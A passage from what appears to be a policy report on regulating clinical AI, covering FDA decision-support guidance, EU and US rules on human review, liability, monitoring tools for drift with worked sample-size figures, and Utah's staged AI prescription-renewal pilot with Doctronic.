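4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion in effect lets review by clinicians replace review by the FDA. If clinicians can check the basis for a tool's advice and the tool meets the other criteria, its developer does not have to show the FDA how often the advice is wrong. Review by clinicians is a weak substitute, because doctors in experiments often followed wrong advice.

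To meet this criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the tool's inputs, method, data and test results in plain language. The description should cover any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also point out missing or unexpected data. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device partly because clinicians can't see how those cases were distributed across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.

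The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version added conditions Congress never wrote, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

One change concerns tools that give a single recommendation. The FDA still thinks these tools fail the third criterion, because they direct the clinician instead of offering options. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For instance, a tool may name a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", though the guidance gives no threshold for this. Such a tool is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without new legislation.

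The other change concerns software for time-critical decisions, which failed the third criterion under the 2022 guidance. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that the agency no longer considers time pressure under the third criterion but still does under the fourth. Law firms read the January text differently, partly because it kept the old wording in one place. A commentary in the National Law Review suggested that this was an oversight, and the FDA deleted the wording when it reissued the guidance on 29 January.

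The current text leaves some room for argument about time-critical software. One passage says that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. A later passage sounds more flexible. It lists time pressure and the level of automation as matters the FDA considers, and explains that urgency increases automation bias. The strict reading seems safer, since the guidance treats every time-critical tool among its examples as a device. The new tolerance for single recommendations doesn't help these tools, because they still fail the fourth criterion.

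These examples from the guidance show where the line falls:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules | One appropriate output, with time to check it |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Device | Too little time to check |
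| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce device rules | One appropriate output, with time to check it |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke from the patient's record | Device | Specific, time-critical output |
| Highlights abnormalities in an image | Device | Analyses a medical image |

The sepsis example closely resembles the Epic Sepsis Model, although the guidance names no products and is not binding.

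Developers set numerical accuracy targets for individual devices in the studies they run to win authorisation. Before its study, the developer of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, set targets of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. These targets applied only to that product and that disease. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018.

### Tools that advise patients

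The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals, so the guidance treats software that gives recommendations to patients or carers as a device. However, the FDA does not review every health app, because under separate policies it does not enforce the rules for some low-risk software.

Whether a product is a device also depends on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview. A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital may therefore not be reviewed at all, even though a sepsis alert that a nurse or doctor checks is a device.

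The FDA is considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. It published a discussion paper in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, describes a scheme that would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Functions for patients might rank higher than the same functions for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. The proposed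 tests would penalise a chatbot for missing emergencies, sending everyone to hospital, refusing too much or showing false confidence. They would also compare performance across demographic groups, dialects and literacy levels.

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, describes UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025, as using a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol underneath. The two sources may define a generative AI device differently.

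### Human review under European law

In the EU, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an independent body under the Medical Device Regulation. The EU AI Act adds duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

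For medical tools, Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. A tool that places orders within fixed limits (level A3 in the scale by Liu and Liu) might therefore comply if someone could monitor it and step in. The article concerns what overseers are able to do and sets no standard for how many errors they must catch.

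These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Medical example | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields | Triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
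| AI in products that other EU laws regulate | Software that reads mammograms | 2 August 2028 |

Manufacturers had hoped to avoid the second set of duties. According to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry body wanted AI requirements to come only through the existing device laws, but negotiators kept medical devices in the high-risk regime. A separate proposal from December 2025 to revise the device laws, which the European Parliament (2025) summarises, could still move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's annex, where, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they would face lighter rules.

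Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. When such decisions use health data, they usually need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

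Guidelines from European data protection authorities say that a decision counts as human only if the person reviewing it has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant data, rather than making a token gesture. By that standard, a doctor who signed off on a batch of denials without opening the files would not have reviewed them.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

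The case was about credit, so its effect on medicine is uncertain. But the same reasoning could apply to a European insurer whose staff almost always accepted a predicted length of stay. It is harder to apply to a risk score that prompts a doctor to examine a patient, since the examination can easily change the outcome. Breast screening software that automatically sets whether one or two radiologists read a scan falls between these cases, because a radiologist still decides whether to recall the woman.

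Where Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions under a contract or with consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. That review can happen after the decision, like an appeal, so it may not prevent an error. Patients who don't know that software was involved are also unlikely to ask for a review.

### Who may deny an insurance claim

US state laws on insurers are more specific about what the reviewer must do. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make that decision. The reviewer must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. The software may not base its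 output solely on data about groups of patients.

Arizona, Nebraska and Texas have passed laws with the same aim but different tests:

| State law | In force from | What it requires before a denial |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A qualified professional decides after considering the recommendation, history and circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make the decision, wholly or partly |
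| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | An AI tool may not be the sole basis for the decision |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director reviews the case individually and uses independent judgement |

Nebraska's test seems easiest to satisfy, because an insurer could point to almost any further reason for a denial. California's and Arizona's tests describe the review itself, and denials as fast as those reported at Cigna would fail both. None of the four laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum number of cases per reviewer, so a regulator would have to examine an insurer's records to find out whether its reviews were real.

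California's rule works like one-sided deferral. An insurer may let software approve a request but must pass any possible denial to a professional. This protects patients from mistaken automatic denials, which harm them more than mistaken approvals do, and leaves the insurer to pay for those approvals.

State laws do not apply to every health plan. Federal law largely exempts plans in which the employer pays workers' medical costs directly, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through a job. Medicare Advantage plans, the subject of the lawsuit against UnitedHealth, follow federal rules, which require a physician or another appropriate professional with relevant expertise to review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary.

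### Uneven error between patient groups

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the health department, HHS, applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

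CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* reproduces the regulation, which prohibits hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through their use of tools that support patient care decisions. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

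The duty to search for risky tools therefore depends on a tool's inputs rather than its errors. The care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital could have left it off the list even though it underestimated Black patients' needs. The general prohibition would still apply to it. The diabetes model that became more accurate when it included race would go on the list. The regulation does not prohibit such inputs, but a cautious hospital might remove them to save trouble, which would make the predictions worse.

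The regulation appears to be still in force but unlikely to be enforced. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, as HHS (2026) announced in June. That case concerned gender identity, and the section on decision support tools was still in the published regulations in February 2026. The American College of Radiology notes that hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, but that a reorganisation of HHS and the removal of online guidance have made the department's enforcement plans unclear. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases that rest on unequal results alone. Most of the gaps in error rates described earlier would lead to such cases, because nobody intended them.

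Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has required developers of certified electronic health records to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. These include the tool's intended use, its inputs, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how well it performed in tests. A developer may answer that it has no results from local patients, and the rule does not cover tools that a hospital buys from another company.

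In December 2025 HHS proposed to abolish these disclosures as part of a wider plan to reduce regulation. A hospital that relies on them should check whether the change is final, and could require the same information in its contracts.

The EU AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. Where appropriate, their instructions must also report performance for particular groups. These duties start on the same dates as Article 14. But developers can't measure a gap in performance between groups without data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR restricts. The July 2026 amendments widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

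### Who is responsible for a mistake?

In the United States, a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis usually sues under state negligence law and must show that the care fell below a reasonable professional standard. The same test applies when a doctor uses AI, so the doctor can't defend a careless decision merely by saying that the software recommended it. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, said in 2024 that physicians remain responsible for how they use AI.

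Doctors' organisations want developers to take more responsibility for medical AI. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. Its policy says that developers of autonomous systems should accept and insure against liability for the systems' failures, and that an organisation that forces doctors to use a tool should be liable if the requirement stops them from avoiding harm. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA in October 2026 to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The FDA can order developers to test and monitor their products, but state courts mostly decide who pays damages.

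European law is about to make claims against developers easier. A revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the causal link, provided the patient shows that at least one of them is likely.

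The case for holding developers liable is strongest for faults that a doctor can't see, such as a model that learned to predict the cost of care instead of the need for it. It is weaker when the harm comes from how a hospital set up the tool. Epic, for example, lets each health system choose the alert threshold for its sepsis model. If a patient's sepsis went unnoticed because a hospital had raised the threshold to reduce alerts, the hospital would have been better placed than the developer or the doctor to prevent that. A written record of who chose the threshold, and why, would help a court decide who is liable.

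## When should a system be paused, and when may human review be relaxed?

A hospital tests a tool on past patients but uses it on future ones, and the two groups can differ more each year. The hospital therefore needs a rule, written before launch, for when to switch the tool off. Evidence from use can also support letting the tool act with fewer human checks.

### How a safe tool becomes unsafe

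*Drift* is a change over time in how well a tool performs, even if its software stays the same. It often begins with a change in patients. For example, a hospital that opens a cancer unit will admit more people with low white cell counts, and a sepsis model trained on other patients may misinterpret those counts.

Record-keeping also changes. If staff start to record chest pain under a new code and the tool still checks only for the old one, it will score those patients as if they had no chest pain. New treatment habits are harder to spot. Suppose doctors used to give a drug only to healthier patients, so a tool learned to link the drug with low risk. If doctors begin giving it to sicker patients, the tool will underestimate those patients' risk.

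The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020 because of drift. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, and the model was raising spurious alerts (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). Staff notice extra alerts quickly. If the pandemic had made the model miss more sepsis instead, the hospital might have taken months to find out.

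A tool's own alerts can also distort the outcomes that a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone steps in, and that staff who see an alert prevent half of the deteriorations it warns of:

| | Alerts hidden from staff | Alerts shown to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, but did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
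| Not flagged, and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The tool is as good as before and has helped 40 patients, but both measures have fallen. A hospital that relied on those measures might switch off a working tool. Retraining on the new records could do further damage, because the model would learn that patients like those 40 are at low risk.

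Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

The cleanest way to measure the tool is to hide its alerts for a random sample of patients, but some of those patients would lose a useful warning. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can ask clinicians to judge a sample of cases from the full record, including cases the tool did not flag.

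### What a rule for suspension must specify

A promise to pause a tool if it "becomes unsafe" is too vague for staff to act on. The table shows what a usable rule could contain, for an imaginary sepsis tool:

| What the rule specifies | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of sepsis cases that the tool flagged before a doctor suspected sepsis |
| Limit | Pause the tool if it missed 10 or more of 29 cases |
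| Time window | Each new batch of 29 cases; if a batch takes over six months, doctors examine every missed case |
| Patient groups | A separate count for each age band, sex, race and main language |
| Who may switch it off | The senior doctor or nurse on duty, without asking the vendor |
| What replaces it | Nurses check vital signs against a checklist every four hours |
| How it restarts | A committee finds the cause, then tests the repaired tool with its alerts hidden |

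The right limit for pausing a tool depends on what would replace it. At the children's hospital in Philadelphia, for example, the existing tool caught 39% of critical events. If the new system's sensitivity fell from 73% to 60%, the old tool would still miss 21 more of every 100 events than the new one, although it might raise fewer false alarms. The hospital would probably do better to keep the new system running, add manual checks and look for the fault. But if staff no longer know how to do the manual checks, the hospital has no safe way to pause the tool.

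A hospital can also restrict a tool without switching it off. Liu and Liu propose controls for withholding, downgrading or suspending its actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. For example, a tool that places orders by itself could go back to drafting them for a doctor to approve. If a fault affects only one patient group, the hospital can pass that group's cases to clinicians and keep using the tool for everyone else.

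### How many patients a check needs

The limit of 10 misses in 29 cases comes from a standard sample-size calculation. Suppose that a tool had a sensitivity of 80% at launch and the hospital wants to know if it has fallen to 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it has happened. The number of patients with the condition that it needs is

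n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% and 80%. A tool with 80% sensitivity misses about 6 of 29 cases on average, and one with 60% sensitivity misses about 12. A rule that pauses a tool at 10 misses would stop the first about 5% of the time and the second about 79%.

Twenty-nine cases may sound easy to collect, but most patients don't have the condition. At the 3.3% sepsis rate in the four health systems that used the newer Epic model, 29 cases require about 880 patients. If the hospital wants to check a group that makes up 5% of its admissions, it needs 880 patients from that group, or about 17,600 admissions in all. For a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year, the waiting times are:

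| Group checked | Admissions needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 880 | 16 days |
| A group with 20% of admissions | 4,400 | 11 weeks |
| A group with 5% of admissions | 17,600 | 11 months |
| A group with 1% of admissions | 88,000 | 4.4 years |

The hospital would notice a general failure within weeks but could take almost a year to notice the same failure in the 5% group. By then the tool would have missed about 12 of that group's sepsis cases instead of 6. If sensitivity fell to 60% in that group alone, the hospital's overall sensitivity would fall only from 80% to 79%, which would give little warning.

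Smaller declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% requires about 109 cases, which for the 5% group means 66,000 admissions, or more than three years.

A hospital can shorten the wait to about 14 cases by accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 5%. That may be reasonable if it first responds to an alarm by reading the missed patients' records, which takes little effort, but not if it first switches off the tool. Checking more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. With ten independent groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, about 40% of rounds would produce at least one.

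Hospitals can also pool their counts if they use the same version of the tool and similar thresholds. Another early sign is the share of each group's patients that the tool flags, which staff can measure without waiting for diagnoses. If a tool that normally flags 8% of a group starts flagging 2%, a hospital with 1,000 such patients a year could notice within a month or two. The hospital would still have to find out whether the patients or the tool had changed.

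For the smallest patient groups, no statistical rule will work in time. A hospital can instead investigate every missed case as a possible fault, and keep clinician review for these patients after relaxing it for others.

### What hospitals do after launch

Some hospitals monitor their tools closely, such as the children's hospital in Toronto, which runs nightly checks, but it is hard to say how common this is. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

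The title of Yesil's article claims more than this evidence supports. A study may end soon after launch or leave out routine monitoring, so a hospital may have had oversight that the study did not report. Twelve studies are also too few to show that such reporting is absent everywhere. Even if they were a random sample, about one in five of all such studies could report oversight and a sample of twelve could still include none of them. The review does suggest that researchers rarely see oversight after launch as worth reporting, which makes it hard for other hospitals to learn how to do it.

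Most hospitals also lack a good benchmark for a tool's performance in use. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Researchers had evaluated only three devices on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission. The other devices may have useful evidence from past records, but that evidence can't show what happens once staff respond to the tool. A hospital may therefore have to measure its own baseline in the first months of use.

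### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing how to relax human review in stages. Software from Doctronic, a health chatbot company, renews existing prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company during the trial. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

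The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025 despite its title, allows the software to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. It first checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the drug requires.

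The software must pass a case to a physician if it falls outside guidelines, is too complex, contains conflicting information, suggests a complication from the drug, or involves a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the software can't identify the patient or read the prescription, it makes no decision and gives the patient an email address for technical support instead of passing the case to a clinician. A patient who is about to run out of a heart drug may need a clinician.

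Utah has since approved trials by several other companies, including Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health, which issues first prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. The table combines the Doctronic agreement with the state's summary of the Legion trial (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy) and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

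| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician checks every prescription before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| A physician checks prescriptions after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, daily |
| A physician checks a sample | 5–10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | No figure reported |

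Human review takes place before the output takes effect only in the first stage. In the second, a physician may discover a mistake after the patient has started taking the drug. In the third, physicians never see most renewals. If a fault caused 20 wrong renewals in a month, a 5% sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one, and the physician would still have to recognise the error.

### What the first results show

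Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. One or both physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians also reviewed the cases where the software had not recommended renewal and judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

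The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because the second physician looked only at cases where the first had not approved the renewal, so a second opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Utah's 98% threshold for Legion, though the comparison is not quite fair because Doctronic's software covers many more kinds of drug. According to *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors often disagree among themselves, even an excellent tool may not reach 98% unless reviewers approve its recommendations without much scrutiny. A high threshold for agreement can therefore reward careless review. Counting harmful errors would be safer,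 with reviewers judging each case before they see the software's recommendation.

However, harmful errors may be too rare to appear in the first stage. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be only a 22% chance of seeing such a case among 250 patients with one renewal each, and a 71% chance among the 1,250 patients in the first two stages combined. The first stage would also reveal little about small groups, since a group that makes up 5% of users would contribute only about 12 of the 250 patients.

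After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Doctronic rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have strong evidence that the programme benefited patients.

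### A request to suspend the trial

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April 2026 calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They objected that the state had not consulted them beforehand, and warned that patients who renew drugs without a proper assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state rejected the demand for an immediate halt the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argues that the programme already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. That is a fair answer to the demand if the reviews were thorough, but it doesn't settle whether the later stages would be safe. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and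 continued physician oversight.

The dispute would have been easier to resolve if the agreement had said what results require a pause. It lists measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians and the number of patients who ask for a physician, but sets no limits for them. It also names no result that would return the software to an earlier stage. The board can only advise, but the state says it can change or cancel the trial at any time and that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before each new stage.

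The state has still made changes. According to its slides, it removed one drug from the approved list, tightened requirements for health records and arranged outside checks of Doctronic's data. It also set up a working group with the board.

Fierce Healthcare reported that physicians were still approving every renewal about seven months into the partnership. It also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second stage, whereas the agreement requires a check of every decision for the next 1,000 patients. On 12 October 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced oversight as a plan that depended on the safety results. The agreement's first 12 months ended later that month, and it allows one extension of up to a year.

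Doctronic also says it can adjust the software to approve more renewals, since physicians found many of its refusals too cautious. The state's slides describe the same caution as a good thing. An adjustment would save some patients a needless wait but in effect lower the approval threshold, and the extra renewals would be the cases in which the software's confidence had been lowest. The agreement rates from the first stage don't cover those renewals, so physicians should check a new batch of them before issue.
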